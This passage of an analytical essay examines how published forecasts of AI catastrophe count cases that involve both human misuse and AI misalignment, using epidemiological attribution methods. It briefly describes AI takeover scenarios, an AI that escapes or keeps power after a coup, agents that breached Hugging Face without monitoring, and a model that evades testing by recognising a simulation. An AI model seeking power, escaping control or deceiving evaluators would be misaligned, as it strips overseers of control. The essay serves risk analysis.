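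A minister might add the two figures and expect to prevent 240 catastrophes out of 200. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, warned about this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He says that once one has eliminated one source of risk, eliminating a second "won't do what it says on the tin". In the ledger where both causes were needed, alignment prevents catastrophe in 140 futures if a government has done nothing about misuse, but in only 100 if it has eliminated misuse. Where either cause was enough, alignment prevents catastrophe in 100 futures in the first case and 140 in the second, so the second programme prevents more than it would alone.

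### The same problem in medicine

Epidemiologists, who have dealt with this problem for decades, often report an *attributable fraction*, the share of cases of a disease that would not have occurred without some exposure, such as smoking. If both causes were needed in the mixed futures, the attributable fraction is 50 per cent for misuse and 70 per cent for misalignment.

*Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* explains why fractions like these can add up to more than 100 per cent. When smoking, inactivity and a lack of fruit and vegetables combine to cause a case of heart disease, researchers attribute the whole case to each of them. Shared causes also give health authorities several ways to prevent the same case. Similarly, a government that can't align AI might still prevent the catastrophe in the 40 mixed futures by keeping AI away from generals,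 as long as both causes were needed.

In 1976, Kenneth Rothman gave epidemiologists a way to analyze such cases. In his model, a *sufficient cause* is a set of conditions that together inevitably produce the disease, and each condition in the set is a *component cause*. Teachers often draw a sufficient cause as a pie with a slice for each component. If any slice is missing, that pie no longer produces the disease, although another pie still might. Rothman's model closely resembles Richard Wright's legal test for causes.

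*Educational note*, an introduction to types of causes, gives the example of a younger woman whose heart attack results partly from smoking and partly from oral contraceptives. If every heart attack in some group of women needed both causes, the attributable fraction would be 100 per cent for smoking and 100 per cent for contraceptives. The fractions can correctly add up to 200 per cent because giving up either would have prevented all of those heart attacks.

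A mixed catastrophe that needed both causes is one pie with a slice of misuse and a slice of misalignment. If either cause was enough, the catastrophe is overdetermined, and there are two complete pies, or sufficient causes, only one of which contains misuse. The same can happen with people. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* notes that someone may by chance acquire all the components of more than one sufficient cause.

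*What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* discusses a distinction Sander Greenland and James Robins introduced between *excess* and *etiologic* cases. An excess case would not have happened without the exposure. In an etiologic case, the exposure played a part, whether or not the person would have become ill anyway. If either cause alone would have been enough in the 40 mixed futures, misuse has 60 excess cases but may have played a part in as many as 100. A prosecutor would be interested in all 100, but a budget office would care about the 60, because eliminating misuse prevents only those.

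Attributable fractions don't divide cases into separate groups, though the same article says people often read them as if they did. After some reports found that the major known risk factors accounted for about a quarter of breast cancers, people concluded that the other three quarters had no known cause. A reader who hears that misuse accounts for half of AI catastrophes may similarly assume that misalignment accounts for the other half, when misalignment's share in the ledger could be as much as 70 per cent.

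One remedy is to estimate the effect of a combination directly. *Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019* does this for groups of factors, such as all dietary risks. It also corrects for factors that work through one another. For example, fruit is good for people partly because it contains fibre, so adding the benefits of fruit to those of fibre counts some of them twice. A forecaster who listed racing as a third cause of AI catastrophe would need a similar correction, since racing does much of its harm by making AI more likely to be misaligned.

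Shares can also fail to add up because each is a share of a different total. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example with two exposures that no worker has at the same time. The attributable fractions are 16.7 and 37.5 per cent, which add up to about 54 per cent, but the two exposures together account for only about 44 per cent of cases. If 10 workers in 1,000 would get cancer anyway, and the first exposure adds 2 cases and the second adds 6, then the first fraction is 2 out of 12 and the second is 6 out of 16. Each total leaves out the cases due to the other exposure. Dividing the 2 and the 6 by the full 18 cases gives 11 and 33 per cent, which add up correctly. In the extreme case, a misuse forecaster who ignored misalignment altogether would find that misuse plays a part in every catastrophe.

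### Splitting the mixed cases

Some people will insist on shares that add up to 100 per cent, so they have to divide the mixed catastrophes between misuse and misalignment. The best-known way to do this comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on dividing what a group gains by cooperating. To apply his method to causes, an analyst removes them one at a time in every possible order, counts the catastrophes each removal prevents, and averages the counts for each cause.

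*Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* sets out the definitions needed for removing causes in sequence. One compares what actually happened to each person with what would have happened if some of the risk factors had been different. With two causes there are only two orders:

| | Removing misuse prevents | Removing misalignment prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed, misuse removed first | 100 | 100 |
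| Both needed, misalignment removed first | 60 | 140 |
| **Average** | **80** | **120** |
| Either enough, misuse removed first | 60 | 140 |
| Either enough, misalignment removed first | 100 | 100 |
| **Average** | **80** | **120** |

The Shapley split therefore attributes 40 per cent of the catastrophes to misuse and 60 per cent to misalignment. The shares add up to the total and don't depend on which cause is listed first. But the split is the same in both halves of the table, because it divides every mixed catastrophe equally between the two causes. A government told that misuse accounts for 80 catastrophes can't tell whether eliminating misuse would prevent 100 or 60. The split is no better at dividing blame, since it would assign a general half the blame for a coup whether he had planned it for years or given one order while drunk.

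The method also takes more work as causes are added, because it needs an estimate for every combination of them. *Metabolic syndrome and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD* applied it to five components of a medical condition, which required estimates for 32 combinations from data on 1,306 people. None of the five shares differed reliably from zero. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such data. If they used four causes (malice, incompetence, incentives and the AI's own aims), they would have to imagine 16 worlds and estimate the risk in each.

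### When one catastrophe happens first

The counting so far assumes that no catastrophe pre-empts another. Statisticians study pre-emption as *competing risks*. In 1760 Daniel Bernoulli calculated that people would live a little over three years longer on average if nobody caught smallpox, which then caused about one death in thirteen. The gain was no larger because the people saved would still die of something else.

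Suppose, as a separate example, that there are 1,000 possible futures. A human takeover can happen only in the 2030s and an AI takeover only in the 2040s, and any human takeover is secure enough to prevent a later AI takeover. People take over in 200 futures. AI takes over in 30 per cent of the remaining 800, which is 240.

| | Human takeover | AI takeover | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 200 | 240 | 560 |
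| With all human takeovers prevented | 0 | 300 | 700 |

Preventing 200 human takeovers reduces the number of catastrophes by only 140, because AI takes over in 60 of those futures instead. The risk of AI takeover can therefore mean the 24 per cent chance that one happens before anything else prevents it, or the 30 per cent chance that one would happen if nobody could carry out a human takeover.

The 24 and 30 per cent figures are both useful, but they combine differently with the 20 per cent for human takeover. Adding 24 gives the correct total of 44 per cent, while adding 30 gives 50, which is too high. Subtracting 6 per cent, the product of 20 and 30 per cent, corrects the total, but the 60 futures behind that 6 per cent are not mixed cases, because each contains a successful dictator and no AI takeover. Subtracting an overlap after using the 24 per cent figure would remove those 60 futures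 twice.

The 30 per cent is also much harder to estimate, because it describes a world that nobody will see if the dictators succeed. The 200 futures with human takeovers might be unusually tense, with a 50 per cent chance that AI would have taken over later. Preventing the human takeovers would then prevent only 100 catastrophes. Anastasios Tsiatis proved in 1975 that nobody can tell whether competing risks are independent just from records of which event came first and when. Choosing between 140 and 100 would therefore require other evidence, even with complete records of all 1,000 futures.

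A smaller problem is that a single ledger can leave out timing. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* describes a person whose exposure causes a death that would otherwise have come later in the study. A count of deaths at the end of the study shows no difference, although the person lost years of life. Similarly, if the general had never given his order, his AI might have waited another eight years before taking over. A ledger for the whole century would show no benefit from removing misuse in that future, even though it delayed the takeover by eight years.

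### How Toby Ord adds up the risks

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) combines many risks into a single estimate, a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe over the next 100 years. Unaligned AI is the largest risk, at one in ten. Engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks of human origin are one in thirty each, and other risks of human origin are one in fifty. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage are one in a thousand each, and the remaining risks are lower.

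In the interview, Wiblin describes one in six as the sum of these risks, but they add up to about 19 per cent, closer to one in five. If the risks were independent, the total would be about 17.8 per cent. One in six is 16.7 per cent, as one might expect from someone who thinks the risks are positively correlated. But Ord says that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, so a difference of one point may just be rounding.

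He does expect "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks", according to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes. The notes also describe a check he recommends, which is to assume that the risks are independent, then as correlated as possible, then as anti-correlated as possible. For the two analysts' 10 and 14 per cent, this gives totals of 22.6, 14 and 24 per cent. If the government would do the same thing at 14 per cent as at 24, it doesn't need to know the overlap.

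An appendix to the book describes some odd effects of combining risks, which are clearest when the numbers are extreme. Two independent risks of 10 and 90 per cent make a total risk of 91 per cent. Eliminating the smaller one reduces the total by only one point, because the other will probably destroy the world anyway. Eliminating the larger one reduces it by 81 points, although that risk is only nine times as likely. Ord notes that this hardly matters when all the risks are small. If the independent risks are 10 and 14 per cent, eliminating the first reduces the total by 8.6 points and eliminating the second reduces it by 12.6, so each reduction is close to the size of the risk itself.

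Ord also uses the idea of a *risk factor*, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without necessarily being one. His main example is war between great powers. He asks what share of the total risk would disappear if such a war were impossible, which is the same measure as the attributable fraction. He guesses about a tenth, equivalent to a one in sixty chance of existential catastrophe, which is more than he assigns to most of the individual risks. This contribution isn't added to the total separately, because war contributes by increasing the other risks. Wiblin and colleagues record him saying that the contributions of risk factors needn't add up to one because they overlap.

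He is more sceptical of stories in which two disasters happen together. If each has a one in a hundred chance and they are independent, the chance of both is one in ten thousand. He calls this a second-order effect and says he struggles to see how such combinations add much risk unless the disasters are correlated, though he would welcome attempts to show otherwise.

That is a reasonable objection to adding a coincidence of two separate catastrophes to the list, but most mixed cases aren't coincidences. The general's AI, for example, takes over because he gave it an army. *Compound existential risk* defines its title term as a catastrophe that requires a combination of events, none of which has to be an existential risk on its own. It gives the example of climate change worsening international tensions and so setting off an AI race. Multiplying the events' separate probabilities would badly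 underestimate the chance of such a combination.

It isn't clear where the general belongs in Ord's estimates. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that his book mentions deliberate misuse of AI but gives it no separate figure, so the one in ten for unaligned AI may or may not include it. Ord's heading for other human-caused risks covers dystopian scenarios, which could include a human takeover using AI. The general might therefore fall under the first heading, the second, both or neither. Ord gives a total instead of leaving readers to add up the parts, so he could have allowed for any overlap or gap, but a reader who borrows only the AI figure can't be sure what it covers.

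A reader who combines Ord's figures with someone else's should also check how much effort to reduce risk each assumes. Ord's one in six assumes that people will respond as the dangers become more obvious. He would say one in three if humanity went on mostly ignoring them. If a misuse estimate assumes that people will respond and a misalignment estimate assumes that they mostly won't, adding them would combine risks from two different futures.

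*A critique of The Precipice* praises Ord's mathematics for combining risks but doubts the numbers he puts into it, because expert judgement has a poor record and nobody can check forecasts of unprecedented events a century ahead. The same concern applies to the ledger, since knowing how to subtract an overlap doesn't help much if the size of the overlap is a guess.

The critique also discusses Ord's advice to divide money among risks in proportion to their contribution to the total risk, if all are equally tractable or nobody knows which is easier to reduce. On the ledger's figures, misuse would get 42 per cent of the budget if both causes were needed in the mixed cases, 38 per cent if either was enough, and 40 per cent under the Shapley split. How responsibility is assigned would therefore make little difference to the budget here, though it would make more if most misuse catastrophes were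 mixed.

### Three ways to report the total

An analyst can avoid double counting by giving the mixed catastrophes a category of their own or by adopting a rule that assigns each of them to misuse or misalignment. For the ledger, the results are:

| Format | Misuse | Misalignment | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate mixed category | 6% | 10% | 4% | 20% |
| Misuse takes priority | 10% | 10% | – | 20% |
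| Misalignment takes priority | 6% | 14% | – | 20% |

The separate category has a counterpart in medicine. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes "causal pie weights", which divide cases among classes of pies instead of among individual exposures, so that the weights add up to 100 per cent. A separate category shows the overlap, but it no longer gives a single figure for the risk from misuse, which could be 6 or 10 per cent. It also groups very different cases together. The failed ruler ends with an AI in charge and the secret loyalty with a person in charge, and readers who think one of these is much worse can't separate them. *Total existential risk* notes that comparing risks by their contribution to a total assumes they are about equally bad, which people dispute for the two kinds of takeover.

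A priority rule is simpler to read, and it suits newspapers and anyone else who must put each catastrophe in one column. But the reader can't see the overlap and may mistake the effect of the rule for a fact about the world. From the same ledger, one analyst can report that the two risks are equal, and another, using a different rule, that misalignment is more than twice as likely. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, also use a fixed order to divide the effects of several risk factors. This makes most sense when the causes occur in a regular sequence. In mixed AI catastrophes they don't, since the general starts the trouble in his case and the AI starts it in the recruited helper's. The power rule looks at who is in charge at the end, so it doesn't require an order, but it also hides the overlap.

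The third format is a full table of overlaps. With only two causes it contains the same information as a separate mixed category, and anyone given the 60, 100 and 40 can reconstruct it. It becomes useful with a third cause. Suppose that recklessness contributes to 10 of the 60 catastrophes from misuse alone, 70 of the 100 from misalignment alone and 30 of the 40 mixed ones:

| | Reckless | Not reckless | Total |
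|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse alone | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Misalignment alone | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Both | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

Misuse now contributes to 100 catastrophes, misalignment to 140 and recklessness to 110, which add up to 350. Misuse and misalignment overlap in 40, misuse and recklessness in 40, and misalignment and recklessness in 100. Subtracting those 180 leaves 170, which is too few because the 30 catastrophes with all three causes were added three times and subtracted three times. Adding them back once gives 200. This last step requires the full table, or at least the number of catastrophes with all three causes.

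The drawback is that the table doubles in size with each further cause. Five causes produce 32 entries, which is more than most readers would read through. An analyst who is unsure whether the total risk is 10 or 30 per cent can also hardly claim to know that one entry is 0.3 per cent rather than 0.1.

For most published estimates, the separate mixed category is the best choice, because readers who prefer a priority rule can apply one themselves. None of the three formats shows how much eliminating one cause would reduce the total, but the analyst can add two numbers that do. Suppose both causes were needed in 30 of the 40 mixed futures and either alone was enough in the other 10. The analyst could then report a total of 20 per cent (6 for misuse alone, 10 for misalignment alone and 4 for both) and add that eliminating misuse would reduce the total by 9 points and eliminating misalignment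 would reduce it by 13.

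## What published estimates count

To add two published risk estimates together, a reader needs to know which catastrophes each one includes. The best evidence is the exact wording of the definitions and questions. This section applies that wording to the five cases, assuming that each takeover spreads to the whole world and happens within the period the estimate covers.

### Carlsmith's six premises

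Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the probability of one particular route to catastrophe. He divides it into six premises about the years up to 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would do for those plans.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
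3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying all six gives the probability that every premise is true. Carlsmith got about 5 per cent in 2021 and raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent in 2022.

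Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that comes from problems with an AI's objectives. An AI that loses money because it misjudged a share price isn't misaligned, since it was trying to do what its designers wanted. Misaligned power-seeking is an active effort to gain or keep power in ways the designers didn't intend, again because of problems with the AI's objectives. Misuse doesn't appear in any of his premises. He grants that designers may have bad intentions, and says there are many other ways to worry about AI.

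Carlsmith's estimate includes the careless deployer's case only because of a decision he makes in a footnote. If a designer thinks a system is likely to seek power and deploys it anyway, it is unclear whether she "intended" the result. Carlsmith counts it as unintended and admits that this "isn't particularly principled". The estimate includes the fearful racer's case for the same reason. It also includes the recruited helper's case, because the AI was seeking power when it escaped, and the failed ruler's case, because nobody intended the AI to keep the country, even if somebody intended the coup.

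The secret loyalty probably doesn't count. In another footnote, Carlsmith imagines that Bob, who cares only about making paper clips, builds Fred, who cares only about the same thing. Fred is fully aligned with Bob, however bad that is for everyone else. The executive's AI is aligned with him in much the same way, but Carlsmith is concerned with disempowerment by systems that people have lost control over.

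His figure is therefore an estimate of misalignment that includes most mixed cases. Adding it to a misuse estimate that covers every attempted coup would count the case of the failed ruler twice.

Readers also risk comparing his figures with forecasts of a more severe outcome. Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, multiplies the first four of his probabilities (65, 80, 40 and 65 per cent) and lists the result, about 14 per cent, beside forecasts of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. But the 14 per cent is for a trillion dollars of damage, which is a much lower threshold. Covid-19 cost the world several times that amount and killed well under 1 per cent of people.

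### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research organisation AI Impacts. Each respondent received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the stated cause and in whether they had a time limit. Two of them had also been in the 2022 survey.

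| Cause named in the question | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | – | – | 5% | 14.4% |

The question about AI advances covers misuse, misalignment and combinations of the two, as long as the outcome is bad enough. Four of the five cases clearly qualify. The secret loyalty case is doubtful, because a human dictator remains in charge and respondents have to decide whether "the human species" has lost its power. The question about control covers the same four cases but probably excludes the secret loyalty case, because the executive still controls his AI.

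Subtracting the second answer from the first doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe from misuse. The medians are 5 per cent for the first and 10 per cent for the second, so the difference is minus 5 percentage points. The difference between the means is minus 3.2 points. Neither should be negative, because if people's inability to control AI wipes them out, then AI advances have wiped them out too, and the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one.

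Each respondent saw only one of the three questions, so nobody contradicted himself. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that it assigned the versions at random to check whether opinions held up when the wording changed. Random groups should have similar opinions, so either chance or the wording explains the gap. Chance looks unlikely, because given the spread of answers in 2023, it would produce a gap in the means this large less than one time in a hundred, and the 2022 gap was in the same direction.

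Naming a mechanism probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul about 1983. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland, and gave higher probabilities.

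For the same reason, subtracting the loss-of-control estimate from the estimate for AI advances would be unsafe even if the result looked plausible. Suppose a survey found 12 per cent for AI advances and 10 per cent for loss of control, but naming the mechanism had raised the second figure by five points. The remainder would appear to be 2 per cent when it should have been 7. The remainder also wouldn't be the risk of misuse, because it would leave out the failed ruler and include purely structural catastrophes without loss of control.

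Another question in the 2023 survey shows how much the format matters. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 per cent among possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9 per cent. That category is at least as broad as the outcome in the other three questions, whose means ranged from 14 to 19 per cent. Respondents may have given a lower figure here because they also had to assign probabilities to good outcomes.

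AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median for the question about AI advances had risen to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3. Portfolio gives no separate figure for the question about control, only a mean of 18.2 per cent for all three versions together. The similarity of these two means doesn't show that the gap between the questions about AI advances and control has closed. The means were also close in 2023, at 16.2 per cent for AI advances and about 16.6 for all three versions, because lower answers to the 100-year question offset higher ones about control.

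The researchers also rated how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. About 70 per cent thought that dangerous groups getting tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46 per cent thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals, so misuse looks like the bigger worry on this question. But Grace and colleagues warn that a scenario can worry people because it is likely or because it would be terrible, so these answers can't replace the missing probabilities.

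Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and had each choose a primary cause from a list of four. Almost all chose loss of control. Allowing only one primary cause prevents double counting, as a priority rule does, but hides the overlap between causes. The answers are also weak evidence about the risk, since the models learned from what people have written about it.

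### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 forecasters spent several months of 2022 debating catastrophic risks. They included AI specialists and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. For extinction, the forecasters estimated the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000", in the wording Hadshar quotes.

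Both questions are about deaths, so neither counts a takeover that kills few people, even if the AI stays in control of the world permanently. If a tenth of humanity died, all five cases would probably count as caused by AI, including the executive's, because "cause" doesn't depend on who gave the orders.

The word "cause" is less helpful when somebody uses AI to design a pathogen. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the tournament's question on whether a genetically engineered pathogen "will be the cause of death" for more than 1 per cent of humans within five years. AI can be the cause of a virus that is itself the cause of death, so if the virus kills an eighth of humanity, a forecaster could reasonably answer yes to both this question and the one about AI. If it kills a thirtieth, it counts only towards the pathogen question, because the death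 toll is too low for the AI one.

The tournament's teams listed bioweapons among the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so some forecasters presumably included such a virus in their AI figure. Whether they also included it in their pathogen figure is unknown.

The same virus, though counted twice among the main risks, might not be counted at all in the tournament's further questions on bioweapons. Those questions covered use by states and by non-state actors, and an AI might not qualify as either. Williams notes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that experts gave fairly high figures for engineered pathogens but not for the particular routes to such a disaster. One possible reason is that they were thinking of a pathogen released by an AI.

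The organisers didn't get their total by adding. They asked for it separately, which makes it possible to compare the superforecasters' medians for 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
| Pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Causes not due to humans | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the above | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% |

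The estimates for the listed causes add up to less than the total in both columns, whereas they would probably add up to more if the forecasters had counted many catastrophes twice. Some overlap is still possible, because the total also covers causes that nobody asked about, medians from separate questions needn't add up, and the pathogen figures come from a survey taken after the tournament. If half of the 0.8 per cent for engineered pathogens was also in the AI figure, the listed causes would account for 7.58 per cent, and other causes would have to make up 1.47 points of the total instead of 1.07, which is just as believable.

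One popular result is hard to interpret because the question's wording changed after the tournament. Superforecasters who answered the later survey had earlier put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.225 per cent. In the survey, they were asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070 and to estimate the chance of "human extinction", with no requirement that AI cause it. Their answer rose to 1 per cent. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was already 1 per cent without that assumption, so some of the rise may reflect the risk of nuclear wars and plagues, which the first question had left out.

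### Later expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely it is that a catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity, both from any source and from AI specifically. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert puts the chance by 2100 at 15 per cent for any source and 10 per cent for AI.

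Subtraction makes much more sense here than in the AI Impacts surveys because the same people answered both questions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the Forecasting Research Institute calculated each respondent's ratio before taking the median. The median expert attributes about two thirds of the risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30 per cent if it is slow. The AI share combines misuse and misalignment, so it doesn't count any mixed case twice.

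The boundary of the AI part is less clear. The report describes the question once as being about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" and elsewhere as being about an "AI-related" one. If a terrorist releases a virus that AI helped design, the resulting catastrophe is AI-related, but one could argue that the terrorist directly caused it. Some respondents thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without it was hard to imagine, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. Two experts who expect the same pandemics could therefore report very different shares for AI.

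The panel also considered smaller disasters, defined as at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. Respondents most often expected these to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, and less often from deliberate weaponisation. The median expert's estimate of a 62 per cent chance by 2050 therefore combines accidents and attacks.

A coup with few deaths could still count towards a different forecast, of how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25 per cent chance that the number will rise from two to four or more. The executive's coup could contribute to that rise, and so could the general's while he still seemed to be in charge. But an ordinary election that is never followed by another could also contribute, so the figure is weak evidence about AI-enabled coups in particular.

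*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives 272 experts' estimates for 24 risks, with separate headings for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for the centralisation of power. The failed ruler fits at least two of these. For 18 of the risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, meaning something like a million deaths or $100 billion of losses, above 10 per cent if the world carried on as usual. Those 18 figures add up to more than 180 per cent, so some futures must contain catastrophes under more than one heading, and adding the figures would be a mistake. This doesn't show that any single catastrophe falls under two headings, because one future can contain two catastrophes.

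### Questions that name a cause

The forecasting website Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) asks forecasters whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode". Companion questions cover other causes, including bioengineering. The first four cases look like AI failures. The executive's case probably isn't one, because his AI did what he trained it to do, although his colleagues might disagree.

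A virus that a terrorist makes with an AI's help is hard to classify for a similar reason. If the AI followed his orders, it worked correctly from his point of view, and the catastrophe belongs under bioengineering. But if its developer had trained it to refuse such requests, it failed by complying. A virus that a misaligned AI designs and releases on its own fits the titles of both questions.

The post *probability of ai caused disaster* describes two much stricter questions, which require an AI system to behave unexpectedly. They exclude any disaster that a human ordered or that resulted from human negligence, such as failing to monitor the AI. The negligence exclusion rules out the cases of the careless deployer and the fearful racer. The exclusion for human orders probably rules out the general's case, since he gave an order to seize the country, and certainly rules out the executive's.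 The recruited helper's case might count if the developer had taken good care of the weights. The agents that broke into Hugging Face might not have qualified even if they had done enough damage, because OpenAI had not run its monitors on them.

A forecasting question that excludes human fault to isolate misalignment also excludes most of the ways misalignment could do serious damage, because somebody has usually been careless by the time an AI can cause a disaster. A low forecast on such a question is therefore compatible with a high risk from misaligned AI.

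The post *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* avoids both the gap and the double counting. It puts AGI catastrophes that come from a loss of control at 9.1 per cent and all other AGI catastrophes at 16.9 per cent, for a total of 26 per cent. The second category covers everything outside the first, so each catastrophe is counted exactly once. The executive and the terrorist with an obedient AI go in the second category, while the failed ruler goes under loss of control, so misalignment in effect takes priority over misuse.

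### Developers' safety reports

A developer can miss a mixed case when assessing a new model, even if it doesn't add up any figures. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 had one part on whether the model could help people make weapons and another on its alignment. The alignment part did include a finding about misuse, that early versions were too willing to follow harmful instructions. But a model with that fault would obey the general too readily, which is almost the opposite of betraying him.

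Tests for weapons misuse usually measure how much a model could help a malicious person, assuming it tries to. Tests for misalignment mostly check whether a model works against honest people. A model could pass the misalignment tests and still keep power for itself after seizing a country on a dishonest person's orders, because it never had that chance in testing. A developer could test for the combination by removing the model's refusals, putting it in a simulated coup and seeing whether it hands over power at the end. A misaligned model could still pass if it recognised the simulation, or if it would hand over power at first and take it back ten years later.

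The OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face breach were meant to measure skill at attacking, but they accidentally exposed misalignment.

### Where the cases fall

The first table assumes that each takeover kills a tenth of humanity, with a final column for what changes if it kills very few.

| Estimate | Careless deployer, fearful racer | Failed ruler | Recruited helper | Secret loyalty | If few people die |
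|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Once | Once | Once | Probably nowhere | No change |
| AI Impacts, AI advances and control | In both questions | In both | In both | Perhaps in the first | No change |
| 2022 tournament | Once | Once | Once | Probably once | Nowhere |
| 2026 expert panel | Once, under AI | Once, under AI | Once, under AI | Probably once, under AI | Nowhere, except perhaps as democratic backsliding |
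| Metaculus | Once | Once | Once | Probably not under AI | Nowhere |
| Questions that exclude human fault | Nowhere | Probably nowhere | Depends on the developer's care | Nowhere | No change if the damage is large |
| Split by loss of control | Once | Once | Once | Once, under the rest | No change if humanity can't recover |

The tournament and Metaculus might count the same catastrophe twice, instead of once, if the killing is done with an engineered virus. The second table shows how such a virus is classified.

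| Estimate | A terrorist makes it with an obedient AI | A misaligned AI makes and releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Not counted | Counted if it helps AI to disempower humanity for good |
| AI Impacts, AI advances | Counted if humanity never recovers | Counted if humanity never recovers |
| AI Impacts, control | Not counted | Counted if humanity never recovers |
| 2022 tournament | Pathogen, and possibly AI | Both, but perhaps not as a bioweapon |
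| 2026 expert panel | Depends on the forecaster | AI |
| Metaculus | Bioengineering, and arguably AI | Both titles fit |
| Questions that exclude human fault | Not counted | Counted if nobody was negligent |
| Split by loss of control | The rest | Loss of control |

None of these seven sets of estimates has a published total that can be shown to count a mixed case twice. Adding the answers within the AI Impacts surveys or the 2026 panel would certainly count mixed cases twice, because one question contains the other, but hardly anyone would add them. Double counting is possible but unproven in three other sets: Carlsmith's figure when added to someone else's estimate of misuse, the AI and pathogen questions in the tournament, and those on Metaculus. The split by loss of control rules out double counting, and the questions that exclude human fault are much more likely to omit a mixed case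 than to count it twice.

It is easier to show what the estimates leave out. Three of the seven don't count a takeover that kills few people, unless it shows up as democratic backsliding. Most of the seven either leave out the secret loyalty case or make it unclear whether they count it. Survey designers could find out how large the overlap is by asking the same respondents one more question: if AI causes a catastrophe, how likely is it that somebody was misusing the AI and the AI was also acting against the people responsible for it?
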